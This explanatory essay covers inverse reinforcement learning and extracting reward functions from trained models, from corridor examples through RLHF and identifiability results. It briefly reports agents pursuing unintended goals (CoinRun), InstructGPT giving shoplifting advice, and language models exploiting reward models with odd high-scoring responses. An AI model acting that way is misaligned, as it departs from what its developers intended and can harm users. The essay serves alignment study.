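# What makes a recovered reward function good, and when extracting one is worthwhile

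## Background: rewards, policies and the inverse problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to maximise a numerical reward. Usually a designer writes the reward and a training algorithm finds the behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists helicopter aerobatics, route prediction for taxis and the modelling of pedestrians among its uses. Reward extraction is IRL applied to a trained system, such as a language model, that one already has and can query at will.

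An IRL method nearly always returns some reward function. Early researchers used several different standards to judge whether that function was good, and they did not always state them explicitly.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a charger in cell 3. The cell it occupies is the *state*. In each state it has two *actions*, left and right. A *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. In this example, the robot always moves one cell in the direction it chose, or stays put if it hits a wall. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses its actions, such as "always go right". A policy may also be random, giving a probability to each action.

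The *reward function* assigns a number to each state, such as 1 to cell 3 and 0 to the others. (Other versions score actions or transitions as well.) The *return* is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts in cell 1 and always goes right gets discounted rewards of 0, 0, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which add up to 8.1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state. Under "always go right", the three cells have values of 8.1, 9 and 10. No other policy does better from any cell, so this one is *optimal*. States, actions, transitions, rewards and a discount factor together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

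### Posing the problem backwards

Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Fischer (2012) restates it as the task of finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment.

Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem a precise form, and in doing so changed it a little. Russell had asked for *the* reward function behind the behaviour. Ng and Russell characterised the set of *all* reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Write r for the list of rewards, one per state, P* for the table of transition probabilities under the expert's actions, and P for the same table under some alternative action.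 The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative,

(P* − P)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 in every state.

The factor (I − γP*)⁻¹ r is just the list of state values under the expert's policy (I is the identity matrix). The condition therefore requires that the expert's action lead, on average, to a next state at least as valuable as any other action would. For the robot that always goes right, it comes down to three inequalities:

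- in cell 1, 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃ ≥ r₁
- in cell 2, 1.9r₃ ≥ r₁ + 0.9r₂
- in cell 3, r₃ ≥ r₂

The charger reward (0, 0, 1) satisfies all of them. So do (1, 1, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0), the last of which penalises cell 1 and gives the charger zero reward.

The last of these, the all-zero reward, is a well-known problem in the field. If every reward is zero, every return is zero, so all policies are optimal, including one that drives the robot into the left-hand wall for ever. Parr (2024) notes in a set of lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, that R = 0 is a solution for any policy. Making the observed behaviour optimal is therefore not enough to make a recovered reward good, since a function that carries no information about that behaviour can do it.

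Requiring the expert's policy to be strictly better than the alternatives rules out the all-zero reward and every other constant reward, but infinitely many rewards still pass this stricter test. One is (−1, 0, 0.01), which is almost entirely a penalty for being in cell 1.

### Margins and small rewards

To choose from the set, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the expert's policy from the alternatives by a wide margin and that are small and mostly zero. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the problem in modern notation. The objective adds up, over all states, the gap between the value of where the expert's action leads and the value of where the best alternative leads, then subtracts λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. It is maximised subject to the optimality condition and a cap on the size of any reward.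 Without the cap, scaling up all the rewards could widen the margin without limit.

The corridor is small enough to solve by hand. The total margin comes to 3.8r₃ − 2r₁ − 1.8r₂. Suppose that no reward may exceed 1 in size. Then the answer depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty weight λ | Recovered reward (cells 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) |
| between 1.8 and 2 | (−1, 0, 1) |
| between 2 and 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) |
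| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) |

Depending on λ, the method can return either the exact charger reward or the all-zero reward it was meant to exclude. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in general, the all-zero reward is the best solution once λ passes some threshold. They advise searching for a λ just below that threshold, which gives what they call the "simplest" reward. This works in the corridor because the target reward happened to be sparse and positive. A robot whose real reward was (−1, 0, 0) could behave in exactly the same way, and the method would still return the charger reward. The preference for wide margins and few non-zero entries comes from the user's belief about what rewards are usually like, not from the observed behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that Ng and Russell allowed that other heuristics might be useful.

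The results can be fairly good when the target suits the heuristics. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on a 16 × 16 grid where the agent's moves went astray one time in ten. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (a random reward would score about 0), and its optimal policy chose the right action in 94% of the states. They also note that when an expert switches between subgoals, so that its actions conflict over the whole episode, the original formulation is likely to return r = 0. To address this, they split the record into stretches with one subgoal each and recover a separate reward for each stretch.

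### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a machine that could do what an expert does, and used highway driving as their example. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum, with unknown weights, of known features of the state, such as whether the car has just collided with another car or is in the middle lane. For any policy, one can compute the *feature expectations*, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. If the features of the corridor are the three cells, a robot that starts in cell 1 and always goes right has feature expectations of 1, 0.9 and 8.1.

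A policy's expected return is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same return whatever the weights are, and two with nearly the same expectations earn nearly the same return. A learner can match the expert's return by matching its feature expectations, without knowing the expert's weights.

The algorithm begins with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms all the policies found so far by the largest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list, and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin larger than a small tolerance ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a limited number of rounds, and that some mixture of the policies on the list performs within ε of the expert under the expert's own unknown reward.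 The algorithm outputs the list of policies. The weights change from round to round, and Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the underlying reward.

Here, a good reward is one that helps produce a policy as good as the expert's. That standard is sensible for someone who wants the car to drive, but meeting it doesn't justify reading the weights as a description of what the driver cares about.

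### Treating behaviour as evidence

Both of these approaches find many rewards that fit equally well and then choose among them. Maximum entropy IRL makes this choice by changing the assumption about the agent. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the version that Ziebart introduced. Among all policies that match the expert's feature expectations, this method selects the one whose choices are the most random, to avoid assuming anything beyond what the data require. *Causal entropy* measures this randomness as the discounted sum, over time steps, of how unpredictable the action is given the current state. It leaves out the randomness of the environment, because counting that would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

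The standard technique for solving this problem also produces a reward function. It attaches a weight to each matching constraint, and those weights are the weights of the reward function. It alternates between computing the best policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights slightly, until the feature expectations agree.

The resulting model assumes that an agent maximises its return plus a bonus for randomising. It is more likely to choose better actions, but it still sometimes chooses worse ones. In the simplest case, a single choice between two options, the probability of each is proportional to the exponential of its reward. If a robot goes right 88 times in 100, the reward for going right is therefore about 2 higher than the reward for the other option. In an environment without randomness, the same rule holds for whole trajectories. Parr states this assumption on a slide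 and asks beneath it whether it is reasonable.

The all-zero reward explains the robot's behaviour much less well under this assumption. It implies that the robot moves left or right with equal probability, so twenty moves to the right in a row would have a probability of about one in a million. A good reward is now one that makes the observed behaviour probable. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies both margin and maximum entropy methods to language models, describes the maximum entropy principle as choosing the reward that makes the fewest additional assumptions. That is slightly imprecise, because the entropy is that of the policy, and even a very strange reward can induce a suitably random policy.

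Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, does not break the tie at all. It starts from a prior probability for each candidate reward, multiplies it by the probability of the behaviour under that reward, and reports the resulting distribution. In the corridor, the charger reward and the penalty on cell 1 would both keep some probability, in proportions that depend heavily on the prior. "Good" in this case means credible, given the evidence and what one believed beforehand. I find no cheaper way of being honest about ambiguity in this early literature, but

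 even this one is costly to run. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that it had worked only in relatively simple environments, while maximum entropy methods had scaled to simulated robots with continuous controls. Anyone who needs a single function at the end must also pick one from the distribution, and the choice that Ng and Russell faced comes back.

### Rewards for language models

Language models get their rewards by a different route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start from a base model. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers then fit a *reward model* to these comparisons: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher, while a penalty keeps it near the base model. In symbols, training maximises

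average score − β × KL(aligned model ‖ base model).

To compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, one samples responses from the aligned model, divides the probability that the aligned model gives each response by the probability that the base model gives it, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the aligned model shifts towards responses that the base model rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers use the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people judged, and a language model trained hard enough to maximise the reward will find odd responses that score well but aren't good.

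In the terms of the corridor example, the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends after one step, so the return is the score. (One can also treat each word fragment as an action.) Anyone working backwards from such a model knows that a definite reward function existed during training, which nobody can say with confidence of a human driver. But even if training went perfectly, the aligned model is not optimal for that function alone, because it also had to stay close to the base model. Applying the classical condition of Ng and Russell to the score alone would therefore wrongly assume that the model is optimal for it.

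### From a few demonstrations to a whole policy

Classical IRL mostly works from scarce data. Arora and Doshi give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway: recordings of real traffic exist, but nobody has a table of what each driver would do in every contingency. The recordings cover some situations and not others, and, as Gleave and Toyer point out, two rewards that fit them equally well may recommend different actions in states that the expert never visited. (Some differences between rewards, such as scale or potential shaping, never change the optimal policy.)

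Abbeel and Ng give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough for their guarantee to hold. For 64 features, as in their grid experiments, a discount factor of 0.99, an error of at most 1% of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about ten million trajectories. This is a worst-case figure and far fewer are needed in practice, but no human expert would supply anywhere near that many.

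One can sample as many responses from a trained model as computing power allows, to any prompts, including ones no ordinary user would write. With access to the model's internals, one can also compute the probability of each response directly. Reward extraction is therefore close to the case Ng and Russell's first two algorithms address, where the entire policy is known. Their third algorithm uses only a finite set of observed trajectories. They considered this case more realistic, and it still is for human experts.

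Unlimited sampling removes errors caused by too little data. It cannot rule out the all-zero reward or distinguish a charger in cell 3 from a penalty in cell 1, because the three inequalities for the corridor already assumed complete knowledge of the policy.

It also removes the most obvious reason for wanting a reward. Abbeel and Ng needed one as a step towards a policy, because they had only recordings of an expert and wanted a machine that could drive. They did hold that a reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, but their guarantee concerned the policy and did not require recovering the correct reward. Someone who already has the trained model can run it or copy it, so the question is what a reward function would add.

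## Stating which reward is wanted and what it is for

Someone who extracts a reward function from a trained model might want the reward the developers trained it on, the reward that best describes what the model does now, or the reward the developers would have written if they had managed to put their wishes into a formula. They need to say which one they want, because the three can differ unless training was flawless, and a function that is accurate about one can be badly wrong about another.

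In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish the design, revealed and ideal objectives. Calling these the *training reward*, *behavioural reward* and *intended reward* makes them easier to keep apart.

### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents became good at this. When the researchers then put the coin in a random place in each level, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

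This is *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new setting, a system keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires, but behaves as if it had another goal that did equally well in training. A system that loses those abilities in the new setting doesn't count. The reward was correct, since the developers wanted the agents to get the coin and rewarded them for getting it. But a reward for moving right would have produced the same successes in every training level, and it describes the agents' later behaviour better. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity in IRL. An observer who saw only the training levels could not have told the two rewards apart either. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it far more reliably.

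"Move right" is one of several candidate rewards, since "go to the wall" fits the training levels equally well. Langosco and colleagues tested these two by building levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. They also examined its *critic*, which predicts future reward and guides the policy's training. The critic's predictions peaked just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. So an investigator would have identified the wall as the goal from the critic, moving right from the agent's behavior, and the coin from the game's code.

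In CoinRun the training reward and the intended reward are the same function, and only the behaviour departs from it. In InstructGPT, the training, intended and behavioural rewards may all differ. OpenAI trained the model on human comparisons to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet when someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of goal misgeneralisation. They speculate that training included few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the training data as well as "give an informative answer if the question is harmless". But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labellers were split and the rewards on such questions were noisy. If so, the intended reward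 penalises the advice, the training reward scores it inconsistently, and the behavioural reward favours it.

### Which evidence bears on which reward

The best evidence about a training reward is the record of training. In CoinRun that is the game's code. For a language model it is the reward model or, if that isn't available, the comparisons and the labellers' instructions. The trained model's behaviour is indirect evidence, and is reliable only to the extent that training succeeded. IRL applied to the agent's behaviour on CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin would probably return a reward for moving right, which describes the behaviour fairly well, even though training rewarded reaching the coin.

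For the behavioural reward, the most useful observations come from situations where rival rewards would lead to different actions, such as the wall that the agent could walk through. Success rates are weaker evidence than they look. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. That agent got the misplaced coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the trained agent may have done better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Some interest in coins remains possible, because Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it would have.

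It is also worth checking whether *any* reward describes the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an observed path is if the agent is pursuing some goal and if it is following a fixed rule without one. They tried this in a small grid. One agent kept walking to the place where its goal used to be, and the method gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. Another had memorised a route and acted randomly when the researchers moved its starting point, and the method gave it a probability of about 7%. An IRL method would have returned a reward for the second agent too, but that reward would have meant very little. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

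Even where a behavioural reward exists, it applies only in particular circumstances. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent earned points for apples and lost them when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are almost always present and shields are useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Its behaviour over the first 25 steps fits both "shields always matter" and "shields matter while there are monsters", and its later behaviour falls somewhere between the two. Shah and colleagues conclude that there is no unique revealed objective, because on their definition a goal depends on the environment. A claim about a language model's behavioural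 reward should therefore come with a description of the prompts it covers.

Evidence about the intended reward has to come mainly from what the designers say they want, how they instruct labellers, and what they correct. A trained model's behaviour bears on it only if both the training reward captured the intention and the model learned that reward. Classical IRL avoids this difficulty when the person who demonstrates a task is also the person whose preferences are in question. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) deals mainly with that case, and points out that getting the demonstrator's true intentions right is essential for understanding the demonstrator, though not for imitation. With an extracted reward, the demonstrator is the model, so even someone who understood the demonstrator perfectly could be mistaken about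 what the developers intended.

### Defining "good" by the use

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) makes Skalse and Abate's point quantitative by separating what is known about the target reward from its intended use.

What we know about the reward takes the form of constraints, such as "this policy is optimal" or "this episode is at least as good as that one." The rewards that satisfy all the constraints make up the *feasible set*. Its members can differ in systematic ways, such as by potential shaping. More evidence can only shrink the set.

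A use, or *application*, consists of a set of things one could choose and a loss L(r, x), which is the loss from choosing x if r turns out to be the target reward. Lazzati and Metelli list these:

| Use | What one chooses | Loss if r is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a policy | a policy | the difference between its return and the return of the imitated policy |
| Planning in a changed environment | a policy | the return it gives up compared with the best policy there |
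| Constrained planning | a policy whose expected cost stays under a limit | the return it gives up compared with the best policy under the same limit |
| Comparing two trajectories | a number | the error in that number as an estimate of the difference between their returns |
| Comparing two policies | a number | the error in that number as an estimate of the difference between their expected returns |
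| Learning the reward itself | a reward function | its distance from r |

In planning, the loss is the *regret*, which is how much less return the chosen policy earns under the target reward than the best policy would. The last row applies when someone doesn't yet know what the reward will be used for, and it requires choosing a distance between rewards. Lazzati and Metelli use Euclidean distance as their example.

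They say most existing methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the target. This does little harm in imitation, so many early researchers could ignore the ambiguity. It became a problem when people moved recovered rewards to new environments, because the best choice under an arbitrary reward from the set may be a poor choice under the target, and the usual methods don't estimate how poor it could be.

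Lazzati and Metelli propose the *minimax* choice instead. For each possible choice x, find the reward in the feasible set that makes its loss largest. Then take the x for which this largest loss is smallest:

min over x of ( max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x) ).

Lazzati and Metelli call the value of this expression the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for that use. It is the smallest loss that anyone can guarantee, assuming that the target is in the feasible set. If it is too large, a better algorithm won't help, and one needs more evidence or has to accept a weaker guarantee. They note that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm fits this description, since it looks for a policy that does nearly as well as the expert whatever the unknown weights are.

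### An agent that always picks a

Suppose an agent faces a one-step decision among options a, b and c, and always picks a. Assume it picks an option with the highest reward and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The feasible set then contains every reward with r(a) at least as large as r(b) and r(c).

To imitate the agent, pick a. The loss is 0 under every reward in the set, so the evidence is perfectly informative for imitation.

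If a is no longer available, someone who picks b could lose 1, because the target might score a and c at 1 and b at 0. Picking c carries the same risk, because the target might instead score a and b at 1 and c at 0. An even mix of b and c loses at most 0.5, and no other mix guarantees a smaller loss.

Estimating r(a) − r(b) also has a worst-case loss of 0.5, but for a different reason. The difference could be anything from 0 to 1, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.5, which is off by 0.5 if the true difference is 0 or 1.

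Now suppose b is also known to be at least as good as c. When a is unavailable, picking b now loses nothing. But r(a) − r(b) could still be anything from 0 to 1, so the best estimate of that difference and its worst-case error don't change. The table adds two more of Lazzati and Metelli's uses. For constrained planning, the assumed rule allows a at most half of the time.

| Use | Minimax choice | Worst-case loss | After learning that b is at least as good as c |
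|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the agent | a | 0 | 0 |
| Choose without a | even mix of b and c | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choose with a at most half the time | a half the time, b and c a quarter each | 0.25 | 0 |
| Estimate r(a) − r(b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Report the whole reward | 0.5 for every option | 0.87 | 0.87 |

In the last row, the reward with the smallest worst-case distance to the candidates gives every option the same score, 0.5. Like the all-zero reward, it does not preserve the one thing the behaviour had established. Someone who asked for "the reward" because they hadn't settled on a use would get the least useful answer in the table.

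With a trained model, one could learn the extra fact directly by removing option a and observing what the agent does. If the task is only to act as the agent would without a, this experiment also makes the reward unnecessary. But if the agent simply picks the best available option, the experiment can't determine r(a) − r(b), because the agent's choices reveal the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps between them.

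CoinRun is a less artificial example of the same contrast. Suppose that training levels have narrowed the target to two candidates, 10 points for touching the coin or 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In a new level with the coin in the middle, an agent can usually run to the end first and then go back for the coin, which delays the reward slightly only if the coin is the target. The evidence is therefore good enough for planning in that level, though it is no help in deciding which of the two rewards is right.

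### How bad is the worst case?

A 2023 framework by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues is stricter. Under it, evidence is good enough for a use only if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same choice. Lazzati and Metelli object that a small disagreement may not matter. In their example, with the small quantity set at 0.1, one candidate reward scores three options at 1, 0 and 0, and the other scores them at 0.9, 1 and 0. The best option differs, so the evidence fails the stricter test, but always taking the first option loses at most 0.1. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an even mix of the first two options would be better still. This looks like a slip, since an even mix loses 0.5 under the first candidate. The minimax policy takes the first option about 91% of the time and the second about 9%, for a worst-case loss of about 0.09. The slip doesn't affect their main point, which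 is that one can measure the loss an ambiguity could cause.

Choosing an arbitrary reward from the feasible set can lead to a large error. In a simulated driving task, an imagined person, Alice, values passing a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much better she would do under a policy of always steering right than under one of always steering left, given only six pieces of feedback consistent with her values. The true difference is 0.39, but the feasible set allows anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.2, which has a worst-case error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the set could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback does not settle which policy Alice prefers, and a report that gave only the estimate of 0.2 would hide this.

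The uninformativeness also depends on what one assumes about the agent. If the agent that picks a might be choosing an option up to 0.2 worse than the best one, imitation still has a loss of 0, because the copy earns exactly what the original earns. If the goal is instead to do as well as possible in the same situation, picking a is still the minimax choice, but it can now lose 0.2. Assuming perfect optimality removes that 0.2 from the calculation even if the assumption is false. Lazzati and Metelli state explicitly that a stronger assumption shrinks the feasible set and the loss one can compute, but increases the risk of an error one can't compute. A small worst-case loss therefore means little until one knows the assumptions behind it.

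### When the best reward to report is known to be wrong

Lazzati and Metelli show that the minimax reward sometimes isn't a candidate for the target, even though being one seems an obvious minimum requirement for a recovered reward.

Suppose a planner will use the recovered reward to pick the highest-scoring of three options, and there are two candidate rewards. The first scores the options 1, 0 and 0.5, and the second scores them 0, 1 and 0.5. If the planner is given one candidate and the other is the target, its choice loses 1. A reward that scores the third option highest loses only 0.5 whichever candidate is the target, which makes it the minimax reward. Neither candidate, nor any weighted average of the two, scores the third option above the other two.

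In another of their examples, the aim is to get as close as possible to the target on every entry at once, and the minimax reward is zero everywhere even though the all-zero reward is not in the feasible set. Such a function can be the right one to provide for a specified use, but it is certainly false as a description of what the agent is maximising. Anyone who publishes it should say whether they mean it for a specified use or as a description of the agent.

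When the use is known in advance and the policy can be chosen directly, handing over a reward instead can also lead to a larger loss. When a is unavailable, an even mix of b and c limits the loss to 0.5, but no reward function forces an optimal planner to mix. If b scores higher, the planner picks b, and if the two tie, it may pick either one every time, so the worst-case loss goes back up to 1.

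The opposite can also happen. If a is available and the planner needs a reward, any function that ranks a strictly highest has a worst-case loss of 0. An arbitrary member of the feasible set does not have that guarantee. For example, the all-zero reward is in the set, and a planner that receives it might pick c and lose 1. This objection to the all-zero reward is more exact than saying that it carries no information.

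### What a Bayesian would do instead

In minimax reasoning, the most damaging reward in the feasible set determines the answer, however implausible that reward is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that no policy does well in the worst case once the set holds enough reward functions, because no policy can do well under both a typical reward and its opposite. In its simplest example, there are two states, and the target might reward either one. The best policy alternates between them and loses half of the attainable value in either case.

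Bayesian IRL gives each reward a probability, so it can choose the output with the smallest average loss. Ramachandran and Amir did this both for imitation and for learning the reward itself. Lazzati and Metelli say they used the worst case instead of the average because their setting has no probability distribution over rewards, and they know only that the target lies somewhere in the set. They also mention later work by Brown and colleagues that generalises the Bayesian approach with risk measures.

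The two approaches can give different advice on the same evidence. If a Bayesian considers all rewards in the feasible set for a, b and c equally probable, and a is unavailable, then b and c are equally good on average. The expected loss is 0.125 for either, or for any mix of them, so the Bayesian has no reason to prefer the even mix that minimax reasoning requires. If the prior favours b even slightly, the Bayesian picks b every time. For r(a) − r(b), the Bayesian's estimate is about 0.35, compared with the minimax estimate of 0.5, and it will be wrong by about 0.2 on average and by 0.65 at worst.

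These numbers depend on the prior as much as on the agent's choices. Someone convinced that only one option is worth anything, and that it is worth 1, would put r(a) − r(b) at 1 on the same evidence. Seeing the agent pick a more times would not bring the two people's estimates closer, because both already expect it to pick a every time. Shah and colleagues see a similar difficulty in acting on several learned functions that all fit the training data. Requiring the functions to agree may be too conservative, and the result of averaging them may depend heavily on the prior.

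A Bayesian answer guides action better when the prior has a real basis, for instance when one knows roughly what kind of reward the developers used. The worst-case loss is usually more helpful for judging someone else's claim about a recovered reward, because a sceptic who accepts the stated evidence and assumptions can recompute it without sharing the claimant's opinion about which rewards are plausible.

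## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Many reward functions can fit an agent's policy, even when we know the policy exactly, as we nearly can for a trained model, and know the rule that links the agent's choices to its reward. Some differences between these reward functions don't affect anything the agent could do in its present environment, but a few of those differences become serious when the environment changes.

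### Three changes that preserve the ordering of policies

The reward function r(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. In a fixed environment, three kinds of change to this function do not alter the ranking of policies from best to worst.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This scales every return by the same factor, so the better of two policies stays better.

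*Potential shaping* assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The first step of an episode adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the return, and the second, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, the same happens at every later step, and in the end only −Φ(s₀) remains. The returns of all policies that start from the same state therefore change by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

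Adding a constant to the reward is a special case. With γ = 0.9, a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to every reward. This only works if episodes never end, because a terminal state must have a potential of 0. In a game that ends when the player touches a coin, an extra point per step would favour a player who never touches it.

*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a robot on a slippery floor moves forward nine times in ten and slips one time in ten. A reward of 1 for moving forward and 0 for slipping averages 0.9. So does a reward of 0 for moving forward and 9 for slipping, or 2 for moving forward and −9 for slipping. A policy's expected return depends only on these averages, so it stays the same. S′-redistribution also allows the reward for a transition that can't happen to take any value.

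Conversely, if every state is reachable, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order only if some combination of scaling, shaping and S′-redistribution turns one into the other.

### An agent with somewhere to go

A small example has two states, A and B. In A, the action "go" leads to B and the action "stay" leaves the agent in A. B has a single action, which keeps the agent there. The reward is 1 per step in B and 0 in A. With γ = 0.9, the value of B is 10 and the value of A is 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the best action in A is "go".

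Now shape the reward, using these values as the potential:

- "go" pays 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- "stay" pays 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9
- B pays 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0

B was the only source of reward, and the shaped function gives no reward there. Its only non-zero value is a penalty for staying in A. Going to B at once still beats staying in A for ever by 9, since the returns were 9 and 0 and are now 0 and −9. Anyone who read the shaped function as a list of what the agent likes would conclude that the agent is indifferent to B, and nothing the agent does in this environment would contradict them.

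### How much each kind of evidence leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward cannot be detected from different kinds of evidence, even when that evidence is unlimited.

An optimal policy narrows down the reward least. In the shaped version of the example, the reward for "stay" could be −0.01 or −1,000 instead of −0.9, and an optimal agent would behave identically. In general, one can choose any value function, give each optimal action exactly the reward that produces those values, and give every other action any reward too low to make it equally good. Even this limit on the possible rewards holds only if the agent takes *all* its optimal actions some of the time. Otherwise, the all-zero reward fits again.

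Noisily rational agents reveal more, and Skalse and colleagues consider two kinds. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with how good that action would be if the agent acted optimally afterwards. A maximum causal entropy agent accounts for its own future randomness when it plans. Either policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, provided the noise level is known. If it isn't, the scale is lost too, because large rewards with a lot of noise produce the same behaviour as small rewards with little noise. Uncertainty about how rational the agent is can leave much more than the scale undetermined.

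A noisy agent is more informative than a perfect one because its noise depends on how much the options differ in reward. The agent that always picked a gave no information about how b compares with c. An agent that picks a 70% of the time, b 20% and c 10% shows that b is better than c, and by how much. At a noise level of 1, the gap between their rewards is the logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Random errors unrelated to the rewards would not reveal this.

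When the robot in the corridor always went right, a charger in cell 3 and a penalty on cell 1 explained its behaviour equally well. Suppose instead that it maximises return plus an entropy bonus of weight 1, and that its reward depends only on the cell it is in. In cell 3, it then goes right about 74% of the time if it is rewarded for reaching the charger, and about 57% of the time if it is only penalised for being in cell 1. Watching it for long enough would therefore reveal which of the two rewards it has.

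Comparisons, which are used to train reward models, follow the same pattern. Suppose labellers compare stretches of behaviour and make more mistakes when the returns are close, again at a noise level of 1. If they prefer a single step to no step at all 73% of the time, that step is worth 1. Comparing fragments of every length, including empty ones, therefore determines the reward of every reachable transition, but few labellers will compare a fragment with an empty one. Comparing whole episodes instead determines the reward only up to shaping by a potential that is the same in all starting states, and any change to unreachable transitions.

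For language models, labellers usually compare two responses to the same prompt. This leaves the reward a little less certain, because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt raises or lowers both responses' rewards equally and doesn't change the comparison. If a reward model scores the best answer to one question at 5 and the best answer to another at 2, that doesn't necessarily mean people valued the first answer more.

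Labellers who never make mistakes are less informative than labellers who make the right kind of mistake. Suppose error-free labellers always rank three outcomes correctly. Returns of 10, 6 and 0 would explain their rankings, and so would 10, 4 and 0. An even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worth 5, which is less than the middle outcome in the first case and more in the second, so a planner could not use the rankings to choose between the gamble and the middle outcome.

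| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses all its best actions | every change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational policy, noise level known | potential shaping and S′-redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | shaping with equal potential in all starting states; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | impossible transitions only |
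| Error-free comparisons of fragments | scaling and impossible transitions, and in some environments any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero |

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues put their test for when such ambiguity matters, the one that Lazzati and Metelli find too strict, in formal terms. Treat the evidence as a function f of the reward, such as "the noisily rational policy for r", and the intended use as another function g, such as "the best policy for r". The evidence is good enough for the use if

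f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂) for all rewards r₁ and r₂.

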